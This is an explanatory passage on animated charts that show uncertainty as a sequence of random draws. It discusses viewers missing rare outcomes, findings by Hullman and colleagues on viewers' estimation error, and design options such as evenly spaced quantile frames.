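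People watching random draws are particularly likely to miss rare outcomes. An event with a 5% chance of appearing in each frame has a 28% chance of not appearing in the first 25 frames, which take ten seconds. A viewer who stops there may conclude that the event can't happen, even though the chart has no boundary that would suggest a limit.

Sampling error accounted for only a small part of viewers' error in the seawater experiment. The median viewer saw 89 frames per chart. Someone who counted them perfectly would have been off by about 4 percentage points, on average, when the right answer was 76%, but the actual error was 13 points. Hullman and colleagues found no sign that people who watched more frames were more accurate. Most of the error must have come from how people combined the frames, so a longer animation wouldn't fix it.

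Speeding up the frames shows viewers more outcomes per second but makes each one harder to take in, and at a high enough speed the frames would blur into something like a gradient plot. A designer could instead choose frames at evenly spaced quantiles and shuffle them, which would reduce the sampling error for a single quantity without making viewers watch for longer.

Viewers could also mistake the frames for events unfolding in time. If the mark for a bus jumps from 12 minutes to 7 and then to 10, a rider may think the app is revising its forecast. The risk seems greater for charts that already show change over time, such as the job figures, where successive frames could look like successive years. Hullman and colleagues told participants that each frame was a different vial of seawater, which made this mistake unlikely, so their results are a poor guide to how people would interpret an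 unexplained animation.
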